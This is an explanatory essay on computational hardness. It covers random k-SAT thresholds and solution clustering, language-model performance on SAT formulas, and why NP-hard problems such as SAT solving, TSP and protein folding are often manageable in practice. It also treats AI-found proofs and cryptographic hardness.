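If P ≠ NP, every NP-hard problem has some hard instances, but we can't infer from NP-hardness which instances are hard or how common they are. One way to find out is to generate instances at random and measure how hard they are to solve. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with logical formulas, and in 2026 they proved several results that physicists and computer scientists had expected for decades.

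### Counting the solutions of a random formula

Here is a 3SAT formula with four variables and four clauses:

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) and (not b or not c or not d) and (a or not b or d)

Setting a and c to true and b and d to false satisfies every clause. To make a random 3-SAT formula, a program picks three different variables at random for each clause and puts "not" in front of each variable with probability 1/2. Random k-SAT works the same way with k variables in each clause. The clause density, α, is the number of clauses divided by the number of variables, which is 1 in this example. Adding clauses raises the density and makes a solution less likely.

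A simple count gives a density above which solutions almost never exist. There are eight ways to set the three variables in a clause, and only one of them violates it, so any given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8. With n variables and αn clauses, the expected number of satisfying assignments is therefore

2ⁿ × (7/8)^(αn) = (2 × (7/8)^α)ⁿ

If the expression in brackets is below 1, the expected number shrinks towards zero as n grows, so nearly all large formulas are unsatisfiable. This happens when α is above ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. Mathematicians call this a first-moment bound because the first moment of a random quantity is its average.

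In experiments, however, formulas stop being satisfiable at a density of about 4.267. The average is misleading because a few formulas have an enormous number of solutions. At density 4.5, formulas with 1,000 variables have about 10⁴⁰ solutions on average, yet almost all of these formulas have none. If one formula in a million had 10⁴⁶ solutions and the others had none, the average would be the same. Satisfiable formulas tend to have many solutions because some variables can usually be switched without breaking a solution. If 20 variables can be switched freely in one solution, the formula has at least about a million solutions.

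### Easy, hard, easy

In 1991 Peter Cheeseman, Bob Kanefsky and William Taylor reported that the hardest random instances of several NP-complete problems lie near a boundary between instances that nearly always have solutions and instances that almost never do. The next year David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found the same pattern in random 3-SAT, with the hardest formulas at the density where about half are satisfiable. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, reproduced the pattern with MiniSat, a standard solver, on formulas with 75 variables. The median number of guesses the solver made was low at low densities, peaked near 4.26 clauses per variable and then fell.

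A solver like MiniSat guesses the value of a variable, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. At low densities there are so many solutions that most guesses are consistent with at least one. At high densities a wrong guess leads to a contradiction almost at once, so the solver can discard a large part of the search early. Near the boundary there are few solutions or none, and a wrong guess may not produce a contradiction until the solver has made many more guesses. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, add that the rules of thumb solvers use to choose their guesses rely on statistical patterns in the formula that are weakest near the boundary.

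Dense formulas are only comparatively easy. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, at any fixed high density, the proofs such solvers use to show that a formula has no solution still grow exponentially with the number of variables. Raising the density slows this growth but does not make it polynomial.

### A threshold for every clause size

Chvátal and Bruce Reed conjectured in 1992 that each k has a fixed critical density. As n grows, the probability that a formula is satisfiable should approach 1 at any density below it and 0 at any density above it. They proved this for k = 2, where the critical density is 1. In 1999 Ehud Friedgut showed that for larger k the transition from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable becomes ever sharper as n grows. But his theorem did not rule out that the transition keeps moving, for example back and forth between 4.1 and 4.2. Jian Ding,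 Allan Sly and Nike Sun ruled this out in 2015, though only for very large k.

Gaia Carenini proved the conjecture for every k in 2026, and OpenAI published a different proof, found by its AI, shortly afterwards. Carenini showed that the transition is narrow enough to meet a condition set out by Emmanuel Abbe and Andrea Montanari, who had proved that a width of n/(log n)^(1+δ) clauses, for any positive δ, would settle the conjecture. Carenini's earlier paper, *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT*, had fallen just short of this. It reduced the known upper limit on the width from about n/log log n clauses to n/log n, the first improvement in more than 25 years.

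OpenAI's proof is short but hard to read, so Gamarnik (2026) rewrote it for human readers in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*. The proof is based on frozen variables, which have the same value in every solution of the formula. A new clause can make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable only if all k of its variables are frozen, each at the value that fails to satisfy the clause. If f of the n variables are frozen, a random clause makes the formula unsatisfiable with probability (f/2n)ᵏ. With k = 3 and 200 frozen variables out of 1,000, the probability is one in 1,000.

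The proof first shows that frozen variables are rare. If x is frozen and we delete it from every clause that contains it, the shortened clauses must contradict the rest of the formula, because otherwise x could take either value. A few clauses of length k − 1 are then enough to make the rest of the formula unsatisfiable. Adding one random clause of that length lowers the chance that the formula is satisfiable by no more, apart from a small error, than adding about 2n^(1/k) random clauses of length k. If frozen variables were common at some density, adding a modest number of clauses of length k would therefore noticeably lower that chance. But the chance starts at 1 and can't fall below 0, so such drops can happen at only a few densities. Averaged over all the densities considered, the expected number of frozen variables is at most of the order of n^(1/k).

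If we add random clauses one at a time, we can count how many it takes to make the formula unsatisfiable. Leaving out any one clause usually changes this count very little, because frozen variables are rare. The count therefore typically varies by at most the order of n^(1/2 + 1/k) from one random sequence of clauses to another. For k = 3 this is n^(5/6), which becomes negligible compared with n as n grows. The transition is thus sharp, which gives a new proof of Friedgut's result for k-SAT.

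The last part shows that the transition converges to a fixed density as n grows. If we divide the variables into two groups and replace each clause with one whose variables all come from the same group, the formula can only become less likely to be satisfiable. For example, suppose the groups are equal in size, and 20% of the variables in one are frozen and none in the other. With k = 3, a clause drawn from all the variables makes the formula unsatisfiable with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125. A clause drawn from a randomly chosen group does so with probability ½ × 0.1³ = 0.0005, which is four times as high. So a large formula can stay satisfiable at nearly as high a density as the smaller formulas into which it could be divided. If the transition is at 4.2 for some large n, it can't be far below 4.2 for any much larger n, so it must converge.

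The proof does not give the value of the threshold. In *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*, Panchenko (2026) proved that a formula from physics determines it, using arguments that ChatGPT had helped to find. The formula gives the smallest fraction of clauses that an assignment can violate in a very large random instance, and the threshold is the highest density at which this fraction is zero. At any fixed density above the threshold, even the best assignment violates some fixed positive fraction of the clauses. This answers Gamarnik's question of whether the best assignment might violate only a vanishing fraction.

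Panchenko's formula is hard to evaluate, so 4.267 remains a prediction for 3-SAT. Vorobyev (2026) lowered the best upper bound on the threshold from 4.4898 to 4.268 with a computer-checked proof (*An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*). Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026) then lowered it to 4.26678429403, which agrees with the prediction to nine decimal places (*The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*). The best lower bound that Vorobyev lists is only 3.52, which comes from analysing algorithms that find solutions.

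### Solutions that no known algorithm finds

*Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) notes that the threshold proof doesn't provide an efficient way to find solutions at every density where they exist. For large k, solutions exist up to a density of about 2ᵏ ln 2. The best polynomial-time algorithm with a proven guarantee, Amin Coja-Oghlan's Fix (2010), works up to about 2ᵏ ln k / k. At k = 10, these formulas give about 710 and 236.

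Formulas in the gap between the two densities have many solutions. With 1,000 variables, k = 10 and a density of 236, a formula has about 10²⁰¹ solutions on average. But there are about 10³⁰¹ possible assignments, so only about one in 10¹⁰⁰ is a solution, and random guessing will almost never find one.

This gap undermines an early explanation of the easy-hard-easy pattern. In *The Overlap Gap Property*, Gamarnik (2021) describes how physicists suspected that the sharp loss of satisfiability itself caused the difficulty. That fits the experiments with small k, but for large k all known algorithms fail at densities well below the satisfiability threshold. When k is small, the density at which algorithms fail may be much closer to the threshold. Survey propagation, a method physicists developed, is very effective on such formulas, and Gamarnik thinks it might work all the way up to the threshold.

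A problem can also be easier than a lower bound for one algorithm suggests. Bresler and Huang (2021), in *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials*, cite a proof that solvers that guess and backtrack take exponential time above a density of the order of 2ᵏ/k. The algorithm Fix succeeds at densities higher than this by a factor that grows with k.

### Clusters and forbidden distances

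Fix stops working at about the density where the set of solutions changes shape. At lower densities, one can get from almost any solution to almost any other by changing a few variables at a time without leaving the set of solutions. At about 2ᵏ ln k / k, the solutions break up into exponentially many clusters. Two solutions in different clusters differ on a sizeable fraction of all the variables, and any route between them in small steps passes through assignments that violate many clauses. Within a typical solution, nearly every variable is also locked in place, because changing it would require changing a fixed fraction of the others. (Locked variables can take different values in different clusters, unlike the frozen variables in OpenAI's proof.)

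An algorithm that improves an assignment by small changes could easily get stuck in such a landscape. But the clusters contain most of the solutions, not all of them, and Gamarnik warns that an algorithm might find one of the exceptions. To prove that an algorithm fails, theorists need a statement about every solution, such as the overlap gap property. When this property holds, any two good solutions are either close together or far apart, never at an intermediate distance.

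Any stable algorithm, meaning one whose answer changes on only a few variables when the formula changes slightly, fails on formulas with this property. Suppose we run the algorithm on a random formula, then replace the clauses one by one with new random ones, running it again each time, until none of the original clauses remain. The last formula is independent of the first, so their answers differ on about half of the variables. Because each replacement changes the answer only slightly, some formula in between must have an answer that differs from the first on about a quarter of the variables. If no two solutions of these formulas differ by that amount, at least one of the algorithm's answers was wrong. This argument requires the gap to hold between solutions of different formulas in the sequence as well as between solutions of the same formula.

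For random k-SAT, the simple version of the gap appears only at about half the satisfiability threshold, well above the density where Fix stops. Bresler and Huang proved a stronger result by ruling out a pattern among many solutions instead of a distance between two. Their theorem covers low-degree polynomial algorithms, which encode the formula as a list of numbers, compute a polynomial in those numbers for each variable, and round the result to true or false. The degree limits how many pieces of the formula each term can combine. For example, a polynomial of degree 1 is enough to set each variable to true if it appears more often without "not" than with it. The class also includes Fix and versions of survey propagation with a limited number of rounds.

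Bresler and Huang proved that when k is large, all such algorithms fail above a density of about 4.911 × 2ᵏ ln k / k. This is within a factor of five of the density that Fix reaches, but for moderate k the formula gives a density at which there are no solutions to find:

| k | Fix works up to (share of satisfiability threshold) | Low-degree algorithms fail above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 163% |
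| 20 | 22% | 106% |
| 30 | 16% | 80% |
| 100 | 7% | 33% |

These percentages come from only the leading term of each formula, so they are rough for small k. They suggest that the theorem gives no new information about k-SAT until k is a little over 20.

Bresler and Huang believe that the true limit for efficient algorithms is where clustering begins. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* describes this as a conjecture that remains open for polynomial-time algorithms in general. A proof would be a major breakthrough because it would imply that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find a solution whenever one exists. The algorithms of October 2026 that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis work at every density, but they don't affect the conjecture because they take more than polynomial time.

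### Easy problems with the same geometry

The shape of the solution set can't by itself show that a problem is hard. Each clause in an XOR formula requires either an odd or an even number of its variables to be true. Random XOR formulas with three variables per clause have solutions up to a density of about 0.92, and from about 0.82 the solutions form well-separated clusters, much as in k-SAT. Methods that search by making small changes get stuck. But each clause is a linear equation, as in noise-free parity, so Gaussian elimination solves the formula quickly.

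The overlap gap argument doesn't apply to elimination because elimination isn't stable, meaning that changing one equation can change the answer on a large fraction of the variables. Elimination also fails if even a small share of the equations are wrong. For a time, theorists could treat XOR formulas as a special case that depended on exact algebra, and expect the geometry to be a good guide to hardness elsewhere.

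Finding shortest paths is a counterexample that doesn't depend on such algebra. Shuangping Li and Tselil Schramm showed in 2024 that finding the shortest route between two points in a random network has the overlap gap property, meaning that nearly shortest routes tend to share either most of their links or very few. Yet route planners solve this problem quickly with textbook methods, and Li and Schramm proved that low-degree polynomials can also solve it in sparse networks. The shortest route is unstable because closing a single road can change the whole route.

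Theorists also use low-degree polynomials to predict when a pattern hidden in random data is hard to detect. Samuel Hopkins conjectured, roughly, that if polynomials of degree D can't detect the pattern, any noise-tolerant method needs about n^D steps. In 2025 Rares-Darius Buhai and colleagues disproved a strong form of this conjecture. They constructed a problem in which polynomials of degree close to n fail, but a noise-tolerant method succeeds in quasi-polynomial time, meaning the exponent grows only as fast as a power of log n. When n is 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

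Buhai's team designed their problem to break the conjecture, and their method still takes longer than polynomial time. Low-degree bounds remain good evidence about many natural problems, because the best known algorithms for them often stop working just where the bounds predict. But this evidence is about the methods people have thought of so far. An algorithm that used some hidden structure, as elimination does, could succeed where the bounds predict failure, and nobody knows how to rule that out for k-SAT.

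### Language models on random formulas

Random formulas make a useful test of reasoning because a program can generate new ones of any size and adjust their difficulty. Hazra and colleagues tested five models in early 2025: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. The formulas had at most 10 variables. The main test presented them as puzzles about ordering food for a group, in which each person wants at least one dish they like ordered or one they dislike left out. Four of the models did well at low and high densities, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the threshold. R1, which DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, was more accurate near the threshold than the other four were on easy formulas.

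The other models may have relied on superficial clues. For example, a long list of clauses is usually unsatisfiable, so a model can often guess correctly from the length of the prompt. R1's written reasoning looked more like a solver's, with the model guessing values, working out the consequences and backtracking from contradictions. It still made mistakes, such as stopping before trying every possibility or overlooking one clause out of 48.

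Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on larger formulas and found that ordinary accuracy scores were misleading. On formulas with 75 variables, most models answered "satisfiable" almost every time. This gave them nearly perfect scores at density 3.5, where almost every formula has a solution, and scores close to zero at density 5. To remove this effect, the researchers paired each unsatisfiable formula with a version made satisfiable by one small edit, such as deleting a clause. A model got credit only if it classified both versions correctly. Under this rule, always answering "satisfiable" scores zero, and random guessing averages 25%.

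GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right with 25 variables. With 50 variables it got 35%, but this figure is unreliable because only about a fifth of the runs finished within the time limit. Models not trained to reason typically scored below 20% with 25 variables or more. GPT-5 did much better on 2-SAT, which has two variables per clause and can be solved in polynomial time, and its scores stayed high at 50 variables.

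The contrast with 2-SAT suggests that the problem's real difficulty affects the models, but formulas this small are nowhere near a limit set by complexity theory. Ten variables have only 1,024 possible assignments, which a laptop can check in a fraction of a second, and MiniSat solved every formula in both studies. The models were attempting long searches in writing, where one slip can ruin the answer, much like the models that Apple's researchers tested on the Tower of Hanoi. A model that could run a solver would have had little trouble. Few people could settle a 50-variable formula by hand, so failing this test doesn't put a model below the human standard. The scores may already be out of date, since developers have released stronger models since GPT-5, such as GPT-6 Astra.

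### What random formulas imply for general intelligence

Whether k-SAT is hard in practice depends on where the formulas come from. With k = 10 and thousands of variables, random formulas are easy to solve at a density of 50. At 500 they almost certainly have solutions, but no known method can reliably find them, and at 800 they have none. All these formulas are instances of the same NP-complete problem. To use its hardness as an argument against learned general intelligence, a sceptic would have to show that the tasks people do resemble the formulas at density 500. People can't solve those formulas, so a machine could match human performance without solving them.

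Real tasks also differ from random formulas in ways that usually make them easier. In a school timetable, most constraints on a teacher involve only that teacher's own classes, and the same kinds of constraint recur every year. A solver or a learner can exploit these patterns, while a random formula has almost none. ("How can a problem be hard in theory and manageable in practice?" describes how well solvers do on formulas from industry.) People can also often accept an imperfect answer. On average, a random assignment satisfies 87.5% of the clauses in a 3-SAT formula and 99.9% in a 10-SAT formula. A timetable that doesn't meet a few requests may be good enough, but a chip that violates a few constraints may not work at all.

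Random k-SAT gives some reason to expect that very capable AI systems will face barriers. In the 16 years since Coja-Oghlan published Fix, nobody has proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can reach a substantially higher density for large k. If the conjectured barrier is real, no AI system will get past it, however it is trained. That would matter for any plan that requires solving such instances, but it would not prevent AI systems from doing the work that people do.

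Researchers use the term "phase transition" for both the satisfiability threshold and a sudden jump in a model's abilities, but neither implies the other. At the satisfiability threshold, a small change in the formulas makes solutions disappear, regardless of which solver is used. A jump in ability happens when a model changes during training or as developers make it larger, while the tasks stay the same. If a solver's running time on n-variable formulas near the threshold grows as 1.05ⁿ, each thousandfold increase in computing power lets it handle about 142 more variables. Its ability therefore improves steadily, even though solutions disappear abruptly at 4.267 clauses per variable. In the parity experiments, by contrast, the networks improved suddenly although the task had no such threshold.

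## How can a problem be hard in theory and manageable in practice?

Companies routinely deal with NP-hard problems when they check circuit designs, assign crews to flights or plan deliveries. They can do this because their instances have helpful structure, the worst inputs are very rare, a nearly optimal answer is good enough, or solving an easier problem serves the same purpose.

### Solvers that learn from contradictions

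To check whether two circuits always give the same output, a chip designer can write a formula that is satisfiable only if the outputs sometimes differ. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) notes that modern solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables.

Most of these solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which searches by guessing values and backtracking, and also records the cause of each contradiction as a new clause. Suppose a formula contains the clauses (not a or not c or d) and (not a or not c or not d). The solver sets a to true, then sets 20 unrelated variables, and then sets c to true. The first clause now requires d to be true, and the second requires it to be false. The solver traces the contradiction to a and c, adds the clause (not a or not c), and jumps back to just after it set a, where the new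 clause forces c to be false. A solver that only backtracked could run into the same contradiction for every setting of the 20 unrelated variables, or about a million times.

Learning of this kind helps only if contradictions have short causes, and nobody has fully explained why they so often do in industrial formulas. Parameterised complexity offers some possible explanations. Researchers in this field measure running time by the size of the input and by a second number, k, that describes the input's structure, and they try to confine the exponential growth to k. For example, k can be the size of a backdoor, a set of variables whose values, once chosen, leave an easy formula. If a formula with a million variables has a backdoor of 20, a solver can try all 2²⁰ settings, but a backdoor of 200 would have about 10⁶⁰ settings, too many to try. But industrial formulas often have large backdoors,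 and Singh and colleagues report that backdoor size correlates only weakly with running time.

Industrial formulas also tend to divide into clusters of variables with few clauses between them, and solvers do somewhat better when the clusters are clearer. This can't be the whole explanation either, because *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proved that satisfiability remains NP-hard even for formulas with clear clusters. Adding easy formulas that share no variables with a hard one produces a formula that has clear clusters but is still hard.

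Singh and colleagues offer a newer explanation for formulas that come from arithmetic circuits. They split the formula into k chunks and refute it chunk by chunk, carrying forward only a summary of what the earlier chunks imply. The resulting proof has a length of at most the order of

n × k × c × 3^(w+s)

where n is the number of variables, c is the number of clauses in a summary, w measures how tangled each chunk is, and s is the number of clauses from the previous summary that each new one depends on. If w and s are both about log₂ n, the last factor is only about n^3.2, so the whole proof is polynomial. The researchers showed that formulas expressing x + y = y + x for a computer's floating-point numbers can be split up this way. However, a bad split of a similar formula makes the summaries exponentially long, and their theorem about solvers assumes one that makes the right choices.

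A much smaller formula can be too hard for the same solvers. One example, with 420 variables, states that 21 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 20 holes. People can refute it by counting, but CDCL solvers build proofs by combining clauses in pairs, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of the shortest such proof grows exponentially with the number of holes. The number of variables is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which depends on how well the method fits the instance.

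### Bad inputs that a little noise destroys

A linear program is the problem of finding the plan that maximises some quantity, such as profit, within limits on things like labour and steel. The permitted plans form a many-sided solid, and a best plan lies at one of its corners. The simplex method moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the plan at each step. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty described a distorted cube in d dimensions on which a standard version of the method visits all 2ᵈ corners, or about 10¹⁵ for a problem with 50 variables. Yet the method usually solves real problems with hundreds of variables in at most a few thousand steps.

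Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the difference in 2001 with smoothed analysis. An adversary picks the worst linear program it can, random noise with standard deviation σ disturbs the numbers, and difficulty is the expected running time on the result. The distorted cube is slow because the precisely arranged heights of its corners make the walk visit every one, and slight noise ruins that arrangement. Real data contain measurement and rounding errors, so inputs this delicate should almost never occur by accident.

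*Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025) gives the original bound and two later ones. The last column sets d = 100 variables, n = 1,000 constraints and σ = 0.01, and ignores constant factors:

| Year | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | σ⁻³⁰ d⁵⁵ n⁸⁶ | 10⁴²⁸ |
| 2023 | σ^(−3/2) d^(13/4) (log n)^(7/4) | about 90 billion |
| 2025 | σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4) | about 90 million |

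The first bound is enormous at this size, but it showed that growth is polynomial. The newest bound is still far above what people observe. The 2025 paper also proved that no version of the simplex method can depend much less on the noise than this bound does.

Linear programming is not thought to be NP-hard, since Leonid Khachiyan found a polynomial-time method for it in 1979. Smoothed analysis therefore explains only why one method for solving it is fast. Its results for NP-hard problems vary. In 2004 René Beier and Berthold Vöcking showed that noise makes the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit) tractable in this sense but, under standard assumptions, does not make problems like the travelling salesman tractable.

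### Very long tours that are nearly optimal

The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* is an instance with 1,904,711 locations around the world. In December 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a tour that, according to the university, is at most 0.076% longer than the shortest possible.

Programs like Helsgaun's start with a reasonable tour and repeatedly exchange a few links for others that shorten it. For example, if two legs of a tour cross on a flat map, uncrossing them always makes the tour shorter. Knowing how close the result is to the optimum also requires a lower bound on the length of every tour. Each city in a tour has two links, so adding up the two shortest links at every city and halving the total gives a simple lower bound. Concorde, the program that supplied the 0.076% figure, gets much tighter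 bounds from linear programs.

Finding the exact optimum is harder. University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* lists proven optimal tours for 4,663 places in Canada and 9,152 in Argentina, while the best known tour of 71,009 places in China is at most 0.024% longer than the optimum. The best method with a guarantee for every instance takes about 2ⁿ steps for n cities, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis did not improve it. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, explains that translating a tour problem into 3SAT adds too many variables. A natural translation uses one variable for each pair of city and tour position, so 100 cities take 10,000 variables. Even a solver whose exponent was a tenth of the number of variables would then need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, compared with about 2¹⁰⁰ for the direct method.

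Guaranteeing a good approximation also depends on distances behaving as they do on a map. Suppose that buses connect some pairs among 100 towns, and someone wants to visit every town once and return to the start, using only buses. If we set the distance between two towns to 1 when a bus connects them and to 1 million when none does, a bus-only tour has length 100, and any other tour is longer than a million. A method that always found a tour at most 1,000 times as long as the shortest would therefore reveal whether a bus-only tour exists, which is an NP-complete question. So when distances can be arbitrary, guaranteeing even a very poor approximation is NP-hard.

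### The limits of guaranteed approximation

For many problems, theorists now know the best guarantee that any polynomial-time method can give, assuming P ≠ NP. In Max-Cut, for example, the task is to divide people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite teams. Tossing a coin for each person separates half the pairs on average. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a method that is guaranteed to separate, on average, at least about 87.8% as many pairs as the best possible division.

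Their method places each person at a point on a high-dimensional sphere, with rivals as far apart as possible overall. A computer can do this efficiently using semidefinite programming. The method then cuts the sphere in half at random through its centre. If two rivals are at an angle θ, the cut separates them with probability θ/π. The pair also adds (1 − cos θ)/2 to an upper limit on the number of rival pairs that any division could separate. The probability is always at least 0.878 times the pair's contribution to the limit. The ratio is lowest at about 134 degrees, where the probability is 0.742 and the contribution is 0.845.

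Whether a better method could guarantee more depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Imagine a set of clocks and a list of constraints such as "clock B is three hours ahead of clock A". Setting A fixes every clock that shares a constraint with it. If all the constraints can hold together, the problem is easy, because one can try each setting of A and follow the consequences. If a few constraints are wrong, following them spreads the errors, much as in noisy parity. Khot conjectured that, when each clock has enough possible positions, it is NP-hard to distinguish lists in which 99% of the constraints can hold from lists in which at most 1% can. The conjecture also covers percentages even closer to 100 and 0.

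*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, including an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The release also included proofs of the conjecture's main consequences, for Max-Cut and for constraint satisfaction problems in general, that do not rely on the conjecture itself. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better approximation for these problems than semidefinite programming does. This was already known for 3SAT, because Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that it is NP-hard to guarantee satisfying more than 87.5% of clauses, the share that a random assignment satisfies on average.

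Unless P = NP, no learned system, however capable, can guarantee 90% of the best cut on every network in polynomial time. By this measure, a superhuman AI could not improve on a short program from 1995. The limit matters most when an opponent chooses the input or someone needs a guarantee in advance. It does not restrict performance on a particular network. For instance, if the computer can place every pair of rivals at opposite points of the sphere, the random cut separates them all. The theorem also does not apply to the travelling salesman's tours on a map, because geography supplies structure that the hard instances lack.

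### Proteins that evolved to fold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard even in a highly simplified model. In this model, the chain lies on a grid, each amino acid either repels water or does not, and the best fold brings the most water-repelling amino acids together. Trying every shape is infeasible, since a chain with 100 joints and three positions for each has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes.

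Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 nevertheless predicted the structures of natural proteins very accurately in a 2020 blind test against laboratory measurements. Its median error for the protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom. It had learned from roughly 170,000 known structures, and it also compared each protein with related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation that enlarges one may survive only alongside a mutation that shrinks the other, so positions that change together are probably close together.

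AlphaFold predicts the shapes that evolved proteins actually take, which is what biologists want, whereas the theorem is about finding the lowest-energy shape of any sequence. Evolution has mostly removed sequences that do not fold quickly and reliably. If a chain did encode a hard instance, the physical molecule would probably also fail to reach its lowest-energy shape, so that shape would be of little biological interest. However, AlphaFold 2 was much less accurate when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare, and its success is no evidence that it could fold arbitrary chains.

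### Theorems that AI proved in 2026

Mathematics is a strong test of whether hardness theorems restrict intelligent systems, because deciding whether a statement has a short proof is NP-complete. The input is a statement and a number L, and the problem is to decide whether the statement has a formal proof of at most L symbols. Running time is measured against L as well as the statement's length. A computer can check a proposed proof quickly, so the problem is in NP. It is also NP-hard, because whenever a 3SAT formula has a solution, there is a short proof of that fact, which gives the solution and checks each clause. An efficient method for finding short proofs would therefore solve 3SAT efficiently. Kurt Gödel raised essentially this problem in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann.

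In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Even with only two options per line, a blind search would have had about 10 to the power of 5 million combinations to try.

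This doesn't conflict with NP-completeness, which implies only that, unless P = NP, no efficient method finds a short proof of every statement that has one. The Riemann hypothesis is a single statement, so its difficulty has no growth rate. Mathematicians also choose conjectures for their connections to other ideas, and a prover can use those connections. The statement that a particular random formula with a million variables has a solution can also be a theorem, but there may be no better way to prove it than to search for a solution. The AI systems also didn't have to succeed on every problem they tried.

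One of the October results shows how a new idea can replace a search. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four by finding a network of 1,581 points that cannot be coloured this way with only four colours, and Jaan Parts later reduced the network to 509 points. When OpenAI announced that five colours were not enough either, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch assumed that its AI had found a bigger network. As Gasarch (2026) explains in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, the AI had instead proved that any colouring with five colours could be turned into a more orderly kind, and that no colouring of that kind exists.

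A proof can also be short but hard to find. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stood for 27 years before AI refuted it. According to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass produced an elementary 18-page refutation a month later, with extensive help from ChatGPT. People and AI systems with the right ideas found a proof that blind search would never have found.

These results are strong evidence that NP-completeness is a poor predictor of which mathematical problems a learned system can solve. They are weaker evidence about tasks outside mathematics, where there is usually no perfect checker to reject wrong answers during training. The solved problems are also a selected sample, so the remaining ones may be harder on average. We can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems the AI systems attempted.

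P versus NP is still unsolved. Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that there are no good approaches to it, and compared using language models on the problem to having many cavemen work together to reach the moon. Aaronson, by contrast, now thinks a proof that P ≠ NP "is not far". Such a proof would show that no efficient method can find every short proof, but that limit would not prevent an AI from finding the proof that P ≠ NP.

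### Why ciphers need more than P ≠ NP

Practical successes like these depend on avoiding hard instances, whereas a cryptographer needs to produce hard instances on demand. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, a paper from 1995, Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on what kind of hardness exists. He illustrated them with a schoolteacher who wants to embarrass the young Carl Friedrich Gauss by setting a problem that Gauss can't solve, but whose answer the class can check:

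| World | What is true there | What the teacher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something almost as useful | Nothing, since Gauss solves every such problem |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | Find a hard problem only by spending about as long as Gauss would need to solve it |
| Pessiland | NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Set hard problems, but without knowing the answers |
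| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | Set hard problems and know the answers |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Also share the answers with the class in front of Gauss, without Gauss learning them |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs, as multiplying two large primes appears to be. Nearly all modern ciphers need one, because the owner of a key must be able to create a problem together with its answer. Nobody knows how to prove from P ≠ NP that one-way functions exist. A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out only the strict form of Algorithmica, in which P = NP. We could still live in Heuristica, where some instances are hard but almost every message that people encrypt would be easy to read, or in Pessiland, where hard problems are plentiful but useless for keeping secrets.

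The security of today's ciphers therefore rests on experience as well as theory. On 2 December 2026 US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, though without "an immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. ("Which dangerous abilities would hard problems block?" considers what strong ciphers would prevent an AI from doing.)

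### Prediction limited by measurement

Critics of AI also point to chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. In one such system, each step doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Starting from 0.3 gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. Starting from 0.3001 gives almost the same sequence at first, but the difference doubles at each step and reaches about 0.4 after 12 steps. The arithmetic is easy, but a forecaster fails because nobody measured the starting number accurately enough, and measuring it a thousand times more accurately gains only ten more steps.

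Weather behaves in a similar way. If forecast errors double every two days, extending a useful forecast by ten days takes starting measurements 32 times as accurate. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the problem is worse, because errors in small features such as clouds grow faster than errors in large ones. Each improvement in measurement then extends the forecast by less than the one before, and even arbitrarily fine measurements would not extend detailed forecasts beyond a few weeks.

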